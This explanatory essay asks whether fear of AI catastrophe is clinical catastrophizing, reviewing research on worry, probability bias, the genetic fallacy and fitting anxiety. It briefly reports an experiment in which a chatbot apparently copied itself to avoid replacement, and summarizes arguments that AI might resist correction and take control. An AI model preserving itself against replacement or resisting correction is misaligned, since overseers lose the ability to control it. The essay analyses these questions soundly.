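# Telling warranted concern about AI catastrophe from catastrophizing

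## What is catastrophizing, and why is it raised against AI risk arguments?

Catastrophizing is a term from clinical psychology for judging a disaster more likely, or an outcome worse, than the evidence supports. People often do it by asking one "what if" question after another. The Cleveland Clinic gives the example of a student who expects to fail a test, and therefore to fail the class, find no job and perhaps end up homeless. Critics of warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) use the same idea, and sometimes the word. When someone argues that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humanity, these critics reply that the claim reflects an anxiety problem rather than an argument.

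Some critics use clinical terms. The online essay *Paranoia cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns* compares fear of AI with obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, and describes "AI doomers" who read AI news compulsively and hoard supplies. (Opponents coined the label "doomer", and many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, according to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.) In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the newsletter writer daveshap asks "Why are Doomers like this?" while criticizing a paper, and answers with negativity bias, a preference for bad news. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, made a similar diagnosis of Jacob Coxon, whose post on resigning from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

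### From Ellis to current definitions

The earliest use of "catastrophize" in the Oxford English Dictionary is from the psychologist Albert Ellis's *Reason and Emotion in Psychotherapy* (1962), according to Grammarphobia's *Whadda catastastroke* (2008), which reproduces the passage. Ellis wants the patient to notice "his own tendency to catastrophize about inevitable unfortunate situations", in which he tells himself that the situation is terrible and that he cannot stand it. Because these situations are inevitable, the patient is right to expect them, and his mistake is about how bad they are and whether he can bear them. *Theoretical overlap and distinction between rational emotive behavior therapy’s awfulizing* (Waltman and Palermo, 2019) explains that therapists of Ellis's school still concentrate on this mistake, which they call "awfulizing".

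Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, gave more weight to probability. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* (Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen, 2020) summarizes his view that a person who catastrophizes sees total disaster as the most probable outcome and does not consider more likely ones. In panic disorder, the standard example, someone feels their heart pounding, takes it for a heart attack and panics, and the panic escalates. Therapists who follow Beck help patients identify, test and correct such thoughts.

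Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021), in *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, draw two facets of catastrophizing from these early accounts. One is the belief that catastrophes are excessively likely, and the other is the habit of treating situations as more serious than they are. The two often occur together. A more recent definition emphasizes probability. *Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking* (Pike, Alves Anet and colleagues, 2023) defines catastrophizing as overestimating the probability of a catastrophe, which may be "objective", like the death of a loved one, or "subjective", like a forgotten meeting that the person exaggerates into a calamity.

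Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen count more than 3,000 articles on catastrophizing about pain alone, and find no general agreement on what it is. Researchers have described it as a personality trait, a coping strategy, a way of getting help from others and an extreme form of worry. So a critic who uses the word against an argument about AI should say which error they mean, because the two facets call for different evidence. The student in the Cleveland Clinic's example may overestimate the chance of failing, or may be right to expect a fail but wrong to treat it as ruin.

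The second error is harder to make about AI, because human extinction is about as objective a catastrophe as there is, and it is hard to see how someone who fears it could be overrating how bad it would be. They could still treat a lesser event, such as a wave of layoffs or a chatbot that ignores an instruction, as though it were already the end of humanity. But the charge of catastrophizing about AI must mostly be that people overestimate the probability of catastrophe.

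### The Catastrophizing Questionnaire

Before 2021, researchers who wanted to measure catastrophizing in general had to interview people, borrow a scale designed for pain patients, or use a few items from a broader questionnaire. Pike and colleagues developed a questionnaire for it. They tested 31 statements on 117 people, cut them to 25 and tested those on another 117, then gave a final set of 24 to 500 more. Respondents rate how often each statement applied to them over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so totals range from 24 to 120.

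When 100 people took the questionnaire again two months later, their two scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scores correlated at 0.70 with a standard scale of anxiety symptoms and at 0.78 with a scale of lasting, or trait, anxiety. They also helped predict who reported a psychiatric diagnosis, even after the researchers allowed for symptoms of anxiety and depression. The link with behaviour is weaker. Pike and colleagues later had 263 people pump up a virtual balloon for points, at the risk of bursting it. High scorers pumped slightly less when the penalty for a burst was small (a correlation of −0.16), but scores were unrelated to pumping when the penalty was large.

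The questionnaire's designers defined catastrophizing by two components, probability and severity, and were surprised to find that the answers fitted a single underlying trait. They suspect that a wider pool of statements might have separated the two. A high score on the current version does not show whether a person tends to overestimate how likely a bad outcome is or how severe it would be.

A bigger difficulty in applying this to AI is that respondents report how often they have certain thoughts, and nobody checks whether those thoughts are accurate. Two of the 24 statements concern the fate of the world. One is that "we are facing a major environmental disaster that humankind will not survive", and the other is that there will be a world war within a few years. In *Catastrophizing questionnaire*, Faria, Gandini and Campos (2026) gave a Portuguese translation to 334 Brazilian orthodontic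 patients and calculated each statement's loading, which measures how closely answers to it follow the trait behind the whole set. These two statements had the lowest loadings, 0.34 for the environmental disaster and 0.31 for the world war, while the highest was 0.81. Answers to the two were also more closely related than the shared trait could explain, perhaps because both depend on a person's politics or on how much news they read.

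In that sample, expecting a global disaster was a weak sign that someone catastrophizes in general. This is only one sample, in translation, and neither statement is about AI, so I would not rely on it heavily.

 (Correction: that last clause should read "so the result cannot bear much weight".)

In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) looked only at probability, asking 228 Turkish students to rate how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them. Students whose ratings tilted more towards the bad events tended to have more severe symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.66) and anxiety (0.44). Most people lean towards optimism instead. But Booth and colleagues did not compare the ratings with what later happened to the students, so the correlations do not show whose expectations were more accurate.

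### The AI risk argument and the sceptical answer

No single text states the standard case for AI risk, as its critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), but most versions share a core. Companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. Developers shape a system's behaviour through training rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals that differ from ours. Some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI risk, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. If such systems resisted correction and could outmanoeuvre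 the people trying to correct them, humans might lose control for good. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Sceptics deny one or more of these steps. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the subgoal argument rests on a false assumption about how intelligence works, since a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world. She still thinks a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage, even if it were only playing a role. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system would care about survival only if, like a living cell, it had to keep itself in existence by its own activity, which today's language models don't have to do. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a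 Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, disputes an earlier step, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

### Three separate questions

The charge of catastrophizing is about a person's state of mind, which is not part of either case. Critics who make the charge tend to treat three questions as one: whether the person is anxious, whether their argument is well made, and whether its conclusion is true.

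Suppose an anxious tenant warns her landlord that the wiring will start a fire, and her only reason is that she dreamed it. Her argument is worthless, but an electrician may still open the wall and find bare wires. Next door, a calm electrician may test every socket, pass the wiring for good reasons, and be wrong because of a fault inside a sealed box. Whether someone is anxious, whether their argument is good, and whether their conclusion is true are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

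Several sceptics about AI catastrophe separate the question of why people fear it from whether it could happen. The psychologist Berent (2020), in *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, traces the story of an AI takeover to a principle of human cognition, but adds that this does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, lists motives for alarm: attention, investors' interest, rules that would burden competitors, and the desire to stay consistent with earlier statements. Yet Ng concedes that an individual's motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance matter most. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but objects to attacks on the character of the man who made it.

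The Quanta essay both comments on the people who tell stories about AI and examines the evidence for one such story. Its subtitle says that our tales of AI "say more about us than they do about language models". But the essay also goes back to the record of an experiment that Hinton had described to an audience, in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to avoid replacement. The researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". That detail bears on whether Hinton's example supports his conclusion, regardless of his state of mind.

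Both sides can also explain away the other's view psychologically. Critics can attribute worry about AI to negativity bias, and the worried can attribute the critics' view to the ordinary optimism that Booth and colleagues describe, but neither side learns anything about AI this way. Concern should be judged by whether it is warranted, that is, in proportion to the probability and severity that the evidence supports. It can be warranted even when the disaster is unlikely, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down.

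### Four terms from probability

Anyone who says that a person's fear exceeds what the evidence supports is making a claim about probability, even without giving a number. Using numbers may help, since Booth and colleagues cite evidence that the link between symptoms and pessimistic estimates is weaker when people answer in percentages rather than words.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that out of 100 students 10 fail the final exam, and that 6 of those 10 also fail the course. The probability of failing the course given a failed exam is then 6 in 10, or in symbols:

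P(course | exam) = P(course and exam) / P(exam) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6

The probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligent AI can be far higher than the overall probability of catastrophe, and much confusion about AI risk comes from treating the two as the same. Of the two sceptics above who disagree with Hinton, Newport doubts that superintelligent AI will be built, at least by the present labs, while Mitchell doubts that building it would lead to catastrophe.

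A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among cases of a given kind. If 8 of 100 students fail a course, 8% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that a student will fail when nothing else is known about them. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical forum post, gives the example of insurers, who use actuarial tables in this way.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and there is usually more than one to choose from. The same student belongs to the group of everyone on the course and to the group who skipped half the lectures, and those groups may have very different failure rates.

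Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which we can collect for rain but not for human extinction. The forum post similarly argues that the accuracy of any forecast beyond about five years is so hard to estimate that such forecasts are almost useless for policy. If that is right, it counts equally against confident forecasts of safety and of doom.

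## How do people who catastrophize reason?

Psychologists who study catastrophizing often get people to do it aloud, one step at a time. Their main tool is the catastrophizing interview, which Vasey and Borkovec (1992) introduced in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*. They adapted it from a technique therapists use to help patients find the deeper fear beneath an everyday one. Researchers use the interview to see where the reasoning of people who worry a great deal differs from that of people who hardly worry.

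### The catastrophizing interview

In the catastrophizing interview, the participant spends two minutes listing current worries and picks the one that has been most on their mind over the past week. The interviewer asks what worries them about it, then asks what would be frightening or bad about that if it really happened, and repeats the second question for each new answer. The interview ends when the participant runs out of answers, refuses to go on, or gives the same general answer three times (Osleger, 2012, *Can the catastrophizing interview technique be used to develop understanding*). Researchers count the answers, and in the original version participants also rated their distress at each step.

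Suppose a man is worried about a mistake in his tax return. His answers might run like this:

1. The tax office will notice it.
2. They will fine me.
3. I won't be able to pay both the fine and the rent.
4. We will have to move in with my brother.
5. My children will see that I can't look after them.

Someone else who had made the same mistake might stop at the second answer, because they would find a fine merely annoying. Each of the man's answers follows plausibly enough from the one before. If he is making an error, it is probably in how likely he thinks these events are. The interviewer asks only what would be bad if the previous thing had happened, so he can answer without believing that he will ever live with his brother. A long chain of answers is therefore poor evidence of catastrophizing unless we also know how likely the person thinks the events are.

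Vasey and Borkovec compared students who said they worried for at least half of the day with students who worried for a tenth or less. The worriers' chains averaged 14.2 steps and the non-worriers' 9.1, according to Osleger. The worriers' discomfort rose as the chain went on, while the non-worriers' stayed level. With few exceptions, the two groups described the same kinds of events, but the worriers rated the events in their chains as more likely to happen.

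The two groups' chain lengths overlapped more than the averages suggest, with standard deviations of 9.7 steps for the worriers and 6.0 for the non-worriers. If the counts were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly picked worrier would give a longer chain than a randomly picked non-worrier only about two times in three. These students came from the two ends of the range of worry, so they should be easier to tell apart than most people.

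Hazlett-Stevens and Craske (2003) chose the topics for the students, which removed one source of variation. They interviewed students without anxiety and students with symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder, a condition whose main feature is excessive, uncontrollable worry. The anxious students again gave more steps and felt more distress, even though the topics were not necessarily things they worried about. Osleger points out that they were also in a worse mood throughout, which could explain some or all of the difference.

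A smaller study by Provencher and colleagues (2000), with 20 participants, found no reliable difference in the number of steps, but high worriers reached more serious outcomes and rated them as more likely. With so few participants, the study may have missed a real difference in steps by chance. The likelihood ratings come closest to what critics mean by catastrophizing, and they differed between the groups in both this study and the original one.

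### Why worriers can catastrophize about anything

Vasey and Borkovec thought that worriers' chains were longer because of practice. Someone who has asked "what if I'm fined?" many times has a stock of answers ready. If practice were the whole explanation, worriers should produce chains no longer than other people's on a topic they had never considered.

Davey and Levy tested this in *Catastrophic worrying* (1998), a series of six studies. In one, they asked people to imagine being the Statue of Liberty and to say what would worry them, which presumably nobody had rehearsed. Worriers still gave more steps than non-worriers. They also gave more when the starting point was something in their own lives that they felt good about.

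A long chain of feared consequences on one topic doesn't by itself show that a person is catastrophizing. The topic may be dangerous, the person may know a great deal about it, or their job may be to think about what could go wrong. Suppose an engineer lists fifteen ways in which one failure on a bridge could lead to another. If she would have listed as many for a sound bridge, or for a bus timetable, her list is no evidence that this bridge is unsafe. But if she normally has little to say, the list is a good reason to inspect the bridge.

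An argument that ends in disaster can be just as long whether or not the person making it is catastrophizing. A critic who suspects someone of catastrophizing about AI would therefore learn more from how that person thinks about their health, their job and nuclear war than from the length of their argument.

Davey and Levy also ran the interview in reverse, asking what would be good about each answer. Worriers again gave more steps when the topic was the Statue of Liberty, but not when it was their own worry, perhaps because they found it hard to see anything good in it. The Statue of Liberty result suggests that worriers keep going at this kind of task whether the answers are good or bad, so the number of steps measures persistence as much as pessimism.

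Practice may still play some part, because worriers may steer an unfamiliar topic back towards familiar fears. They were more likely than non-worriers to say that the steps in an invented worry were related to worries they already had. They also tended to express their worries in terms of their own inadequacy, whatever the topic, as the man with the tax return does when he gets to his children. According to Osleger, though, the two studies that examined this most directly gave somewhat inconsistent results.

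### Stop rules and mood

One explanation for why worriers persist on almost any topic is that they use a different stop rule, the criterion by which a person decides that they have thought about a worry enough. Davey and Meeten (2016), in *The Perseverative Worry Bout*, contrast two such rules. A person using an "as many as can" rule continues until they have covered everything, while a person using a "feel like continuing" rule stops when they have had enough. Worriers express the first rule in statements such as "I must sort out what is worrying me".

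Startup and Davey, in *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying*, told participants which rule to use. Worriers gave significantly more steps than non-worriers when told to cover as much as possible, but slightly fewer when told to continue only for as long as they felt like it. The second instruction thus removed the difference that had appeared with personal worries, assigned topics and the Statue of Liberty. This suggests that worriers produce long chains because they bring a demanding rule to the task, rather than from a fixed habit.

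The rule's effect depends on mood. Startup and Davey put healthy volunteers into a negative, positive or neutral mood, then asked them to say either what was bad about a situation or what was good about it. The volunteers in a negative mood gave the most steps on both tasks. This is hard to explain if a bad mood works by bringing bad memories to mind, because that should have made it harder to say what was good.

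They propose instead that people use their mood to judge whether they have finished. Someone using the "as many as can" rule is in effect asking whether they have dealt with the problem. If they feel bad, they conclude that they haven't, and carry on. Someone using the other rule is in effect asking whether they want to continue, so they take the same bad feeling as a reason to stop. Davey and Meeten list several experiments in which a bad mood prolonged the task under the first rule and a good mood prolonged it under the second.

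The first combination can reinforce itself. Davey, Eldridge and colleagues found that worriers' mood got worse as they catastrophized during the interview. Worriers who rely on mood to know when to stop are then further from stopping than when they began. People do stop eventually, possibly by changing rules. In a second experiment, participants had moved away from the "as many as can" rule by the end of the interview.

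Worriers may choose the strict rule because they feel responsible. In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Inflated responsibility and the use of stop rules for catastrophic worrying*, Startup and Davey found that high worriers began the task with a stronger sense that they ought to consider every issue fully. They then raised or lowered people's sense of responsibility. Among people in a bad mood, those who felt more responsible gave more steps, and among people in a good mood, they gave fewer. This would be expected if responsibility makes people adopt the strict rule, but as Osleger notes, nobody checked which rule the participants were using.

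Other experiments show that ordinary circumstances can lengthen a chain. Johnston and Davey (1997) showed people television news, and those who saw a negative item became gloomier and then gave more steps about their own worries. Davey, Jubb and Cameron (1996) lowered some participants' confidence in their ability to solve problems, and those participants gave more steps than people whose confidence had gone up. People in these studies didn't have to be anxious by nature to be affected. Someone who spends the evening reading alarming news about a problem they can do nothing about might well catastrophize more than usual.

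Wanting to cover everything is not irrational. A pilot going through a pre-flight checklist has the same aim, but the checklist has a last item, and the pilot's mood doesn't affect whether the flaps work. Davey and Meeten say that people tend to rely on mood when they lack relevant expertise, when the task is complex, or when they think their mood is relevant to it. This can easily happen with a worry that has no agreed test for when it is settled.

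The evidence about stop rules is better than most in this field, because researchers changed the rule and saw behaviour change with it. The claim that worriers use the strict rule in daily life has less support. In a study of 30 people that Osleger describes, those who said they used it tended to give more steps (a correlation of 0.44), but a standard measure of the tendency to worry did not significantly predict the number of steps. This raises some doubt about whether the method captures worry, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

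### Where the sense of danger comes from

Stop rules explain why a chain continues, but not why worriers start one or why they find the events in it more likely than other people do. To explain this, psychologists have studied how anxious people handle information about threats.

*A cognitive model of pathological worry* (Hirsch and Mathews, 2012) attributes much of this worry to two habits: paying attention to threats and interpreting ambiguous things as threatening. In one kind of experiment, people see the word "growth" and then quickly decide whether a string of letters is a real word. Anxious people are relatively quick to recognize "cancer", while others are relatively quick to recognize "plant", which suggests that the two groups interpreted "growth" differently. In another experiment, people with generalized anxiety disorder heard words that can be spelled two ways and more often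 wrote down the threatening one, such as "die" rather than "dye".

These habits appear to cause worry as well as accompany it. Davey and Meeten describe experiments in which high worriers practised giving harmless interpretations to ambiguous scenarios. Afterwards, while trying to concentrate on their breathing, they had fewer negative thoughts than a comparison group. The topics of those thoughts were about equally negative in both groups.

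Hirsch and Mathews add that worriers differ most clearly from others when a threat is moderate or ambiguous. A severe enough threat captures nearly everyone's attention, and everyone sees a threatening meaning when it is obvious. So an anxious and a calm person will disagree most when the evidence can be read in two ways, and the calm reading could then be the mistaken one. The experiments with ambiguous words can't show whose reading is more accurate, because neither sense of "growth" is correct.

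Another explanation is that worriers' pessimism depends on which reasons they can call to mind. In *Worry is reasonable*, MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian (1991) asked chronic worriers and others to judge how likely bad events were to happen to them and to give reasons for and against. Worriers were more pessimistic, and their pessimism was related to how much more easily they could think of reasons why an event would happen than reasons why it wouldn't. If they base their estimates on these reasons, the estimates are sensible given what they have in mind, but the reasons are one-sided. This fits Vasey and Borkovec's idea of a well-stocked memory. But anxious people don't seem to have better memories for threats in general. Davey and Meeten cite a review in which only one of nine studies found that people with generalized anxiety disorder were better at deliberately recalling threatening material.

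On this account, a simple remedy is to make the worrier list reasons why the event would not happen. This would work equally well on someone with an unusually good memory for reassurance.

Anxious people may also treat their anxiety as evidence of danger. Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout (1995), in *If I feel anxious, there must be danger*, gave people short scenarios and asked how dangerous each one was. The scenarios varied in whether they contained objective signs of danger and whether they said the person in them felt anxious. Patients with anxiety disorders gave higher danger ratings when the scenario mentioned anxiety, while people without a disorder relied on the objective signs.

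Inferring danger from a feeling is an error if the feeling has no connection with the danger, and it easily becomes circular, because believing in the danger produces more of the feeling. But feelings can sometimes be a useful guide. *What's the Risk?* (Hengen and Alpers, 2019) cites research on the "affect heuristic", the use of feelings to make quick judgments, which can help when a decision is complex. An experienced nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may be responding to something she has noticed but can't yet name. Her unease is some evidence of a problem because it has been tested against many earlier patients, whereas unease about an event that has never happened has not been tested in this way.

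### Vague worries

People who dwell on a disaster mostly talk to themselves about what might happen rather than picture it in great detail. Borkovec, Ray and Stöber (1998), in *Worry*, describe worry as mainly verbal and often put in general terms, such as "something awful will happen".

Stöber tested this in 1997. Participants chose topics they worried about and topics they didn't, and for each they listed what could go wrong and the possible consequences. Judges then rated how concrete the answers were. Answers about the worrying topics were less concrete, and the more a person worried about a topic, the vaguer their answers were. Stöber, Tepperwien and Staak (2000) repeated the exercise with the catastrophizing interview and, by Osleger's account, got the same result.

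Borkovec and colleagues think that vagueness helps to keep worry going. Abstract words produce faint mental images, which are less upsetting than vivid ones. In an earlier experiment, people afraid of public speaking imagined giving a speech. Those who had spent the preceding minutes worrying showed no change in heart rate, whereas those who had been thinking relaxing or neutral thoughts did. Worry may therefore bring some immediate relief while keeping people from fully facing the fear. Vagueness also makes problems harder to solve, because a thought like "My finances will collapse", unlike "I can't pay the March rent", doesn't suggest a specific next step.

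These studies compare topics that people do and don't worry about, so they can't show whether vagueness causes worry or results from it. People are also vague about things they don't understand well, and they may worry about them for that reason. The judges didn't rate whether the answers were true.

Vagueness is at odds with a common picture of the catastrophizer as someone lost in an elaborate story. The man with the tax return may go through many steps, but each may be vague. Someone who specifies which system fails, what it does next and what would stop it is reasoning less like Stöber's worriers, though the details may still be wrong.

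### How likely worriers think bad events are, and how often they happen

Because the definition of catastrophizing depends on probability, the most direct test is to compare people's estimates with what happens, but few researchers have done this.

Some laboratory experiments can measure errors in people's estimates of frequency, because the experimenter controls the true frequencies. Hengen and Alpers describe one in which participants saw different kinds of pictures, some followed by an electric shock. The shocks came equally often after each kind, but participants overestimated how often they followed pictures of snakes or spiders. Later researchers found a similar bias in socially anxious people, who overestimated how often a shock accompanied an angry face. However, getting a shock after seeing a photograph is very unlike ordinary life.

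In an online survey by Hengen and Alpers, 630 people rated how likely they were to encounter spiders, snakes and common sources of worry, and how likely various bad outcomes were if they did. People who were very afraid of spiders did not expect to meet more of them than other people did, and the same was true of snakes. But both groups thought an encounter was more likely to go badly. They gave higher ratings for every kind of outcome in the survey, and most of all for the thing they feared. High worriers, by contrast, also expected to run into more everyday troubles, and they did not rate physical harm from a spider or snake as any likelier than low worriers did.

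If this carries over to other fears, a fearful person may agree with everyone else about how likely the first event is but exaggerate what it would lead to.

But these ratings may not be overestimates. Hengen and Alpers compared how more and less fearful people rated bad outcomes, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and had no record of what happened to either group. Some of the outcomes were symptoms of panic. A person with a strong fear of spiders is more likely to panic on seeing one, so a high rating may be accurate. Ratings of physical harm, such as being bitten, are better evidence of a mistake, but their correlation with fear of spiders was much weaker (0.29, against 0.84 for panic). An earlier, smaller survey that Hengen and Alpers cite found no difference between patients with anxiety disorders and other people. Both groups overestimated rare risks and underestimated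 common ones.

In their balloon experiment, Pike and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each player's decisions. One term in the model represented how likely the player thought, before any experience with the balloon, that it would burst. If people who catastrophize expect the worst in general, their questionnaire scores should correlate with this term. In the main study, the scores didn't correlate with this or any other term in the model.

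LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, checked whether people's worries came true, which most of this research does not do. They asked 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder to write down their worries over ten days and track the outcomes over thirty days. Of the predictions that could be checked, 91.4% did not come true. The most common result for an individual participant was that none of them did. Participants had expected their worries to come true far more often than they did.

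The last finding is the important one, because giving each worry a 9% chance of coming true would have been about right, but these participants had expected a much higher chance. The sample was small, and everyone in it had a diagnosis and was in a trial of the exercise as a treatment, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the fears of people without the disorder come true.

Borkovec and colleagues suggest that years of false alarms may reinforce worrying instead of teaching people to expect fewer disasters. When someone worries and the disaster doesn't happen, it comes to feel as though the worrying helped, even to people who admit that there is no logical connection. Sometimes worrying does help. If a student revises because she is worried and then passes the exam, a tally of outcomes would still count her worry as one that didn't come true.

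### What these studies leave open

Most of the participants were students or other volunteers without a diagnosis, often in groups of twenty to fifty. Pike and colleagues wrote as recently as 2023 that researchers had done little work on the thinking behind catastrophizing. The better-supported findings, such as the effect of stop rules, come largely from a small group of psychologists using the same interview.

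The worries were also mostly personal ones about work, money, health and relationships, where either a record of similar cases exists or the answer arrives within weeks. A therapist can say that the man with the tax return is overestimating his risk because there is a record of how rarely a mistake of that size ends in eviction. None of these researchers studied worries about events with no record, so we can't tell from their results how well anxious or calm people judge those.

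The interviewer's questions also add steps. After each answer, the interviewer asks what would be bad about it, which people are not normally asked. The question implies that there is something bad to find, and a polite participant will look for it. Even the students who hardly worried produced nine steps on average. Similarly, when a sceptic keeps asking someone how exactly AI could lead to a catastrophe, the questions account for some of the length of the answer.

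Studies of children show more clearly that the interview measures more than worry. Vasey and two colleagues (1994) found that children aged 8 to 11 could elaborate on a worry more than those aged 5 and 6, four of whom could not think of a worry. Turner and Wilson (2010) found that high worriers aged 11 to 13 gave more steps than low worriers, but the researchers could not tell whether some children kept going or stopped early because they thought the interviewer wanted them to.

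Osleger interviewed 88 children aged 9 to 11 and found little relation between the number of steps in a child's chain of answers and the child's tendency to worry. A relation appeared only after she adjusted for other differences, including verbal ability. A child with a larger vocabulary can make a longer chain, and there is no obvious reason this would not also be true of adults. When Osleger read the answers, she found that the high worriers were more likely to jump to something extreme or to go round in circles, a difference that the number of steps largely did not reflect.

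## Can a clinical sign show that an argument is wrong?

Even if a critic shows that someone who fears an AI catastrophe is an anxious person who worries about most things, it doesn't follow that their argument is wrong. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans. But smoke harms people's lungs no matter who noticed it first. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* has an example closer to the charge of catastrophizing. Sigmund Freud would have committed the genetic fallacy if he had said that a patient's reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she needed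 a strong father figure. It would be the same mistake to say that a researcher's reasons for fearing AI must be faulty because the researcher is anxious.

A belief's origin does sometimes bear on whether it is true. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) distinguishes ways of forming beliefs by how often they lead to true ones. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cat on a nearby mat in daylight is almost certainly right, so the origin of this belief is a good reason to accept it. Someone who consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, may have no justification for believing its answer. But the toy is right about half the time, so the belief's origin doesn't show that it is false. To show that, a critic would need what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. His example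 is teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and he thinks such processes are rare.

A belief's origin can be relevant to whether we should accept it, so considering it isn't always a fallacy. If the process that produced a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, the fact that someone holds it is no evidence for it. Suppose a colleague predicts every January that the company will go bankrupt that year. If you put the chance at 5% before she spoke, you should leave it at 5%, because she would have said the same thing in a good year. Her habit is no reason to lower your estimate either.

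If she then hands you the accounts, her habit hardly matters, because you can read them yourself. Likewise, when an anxious person gives reasons for fearing AI, other people can check those reasons.

Klement describes an exception for arguments that depend on the fact that people believe something. Someone might argue that Geoffrey Hinton and other experts would not be alarmed unless there were something to be alarmed about. A critic can fairly respond with another explanation for the alarm, such as temperament or pressure from colleagues. If that explanation is better, the argument fails, though the danger may still be real. The same response works against the claim that AI must be safe because the engineers who build it are calm.

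### Would an anxious person have worried anyway?

To use this reply against a worried person, a critic has to show that the person would have feared AI even if it were safe. This is plausible for some people. The worriers who found more to dread than other people did when they imagined being the Statue of Liberty would probably find something to dread in any new technology. When such a person says that AI is dangerous, we learn little about AI from the statement alone.

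But worry usually depends on more than temperament. In *Determinants of climate anxiety and willingness for climate-friendly behavioral change* (2026), German students were more anxious about climate change if they were anxious by nature, but also if they knew more about its consequences.

Anxiety can also result from a belief. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) cites a New Zealand study in which greater concern about climate change predicted an increase in psychological distress over the following year. If someone is anxious because they concluded that AI may kill them, their anxiety can't have led them to that conclusion. But a critic who meets them a year later can't tell from their symptoms whether the belief or the anxiety came first.

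In the worry-diary trial, most of the checkable predictions did not come true. That doesn't show that worrying about a misfortune is evidence against it, because most specific misfortunes are rare in any given month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misfortune happens to 3 in 100 people, and to 9 in 100 of those who worry about it. Most worriers would still escape it, but they would be three times as likely as the average person to suffer it. Many people who worry about AI also don't predict a catastrophe, since someone who puts the chance at 10% already agrees that it probably won't happen.

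### What clinicians mean by excessive

Clinicians can call a worry excessive when they can compare it with a known, low rate of harm, as with the man and his tax return. But the two sides of the AI debate disagree about how likely catastrophe is. A critic who calls a 10% estimate excessive is assuming that the right figure is lower, so the diagnosis can't be evidence that it is lower. Likewise, someone worried about AI who accuses a calm person of being in denial is assuming that the danger is high.

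Clinicians can assess part of the diagnosis without knowing how dangerous AI is. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* (2021), persistent, problematic worry covers more subjects, occurs more often, lasts longer and is harder to control. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* says that climate anxiety is not a mental disorder but can count as clinically significant when people struggle to control their emotions.

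Suppose two engineers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One thinks about it at work and sleeps well. The other reads AI news until three in the morning and has stopped seeing friends. The second may need a therapist, but the two estimates are identical, so the symptoms can't show that one is less accurate.

### When anxiety is a correct response

Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when it matches its object. Envy of a rival's promotion doesn't fit if the rival was not promoted. Kurth (2018) argues in *The Anxious Mind* that anxiety is often fitting. He describes it as a response to "problematic uncertainty", a possible threat or challenge whose outcome is unclear, and says it prompts people to be careful and find out more. One of his examples is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who has performed more than 400 brain operations and still gets anxious. When Marsh is deciding whether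 to remove more of a tumour, growing anxiety prompts him to stop.

Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, sets out two conditions for fitting anxiety. The outcome must be bad, and the person's evidence must leave open whether it will happen. Kurth adds that the person must have reason to assess the threat further and to reduce their exposure to it. None of these conditions requires the outcome to be likely. Fritz imagines someone has entered you in a lottery against your will. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Fritz thinks some anxiety is fitting whether your slip is one of 1,000 or one of 100,000.

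Anxiety about AI easily meets Fritz's two conditions, since human extinction would be bad and few people think the evidence completely settles whether AI will cause it. But Fritz concludes that almost everyone has grounds for anxiety about an enormous range of possible events, such as cancer, war, identity theft and car accidents. Showing that anxiety about AI is fitting in this sense therefore does little to support the worried side.

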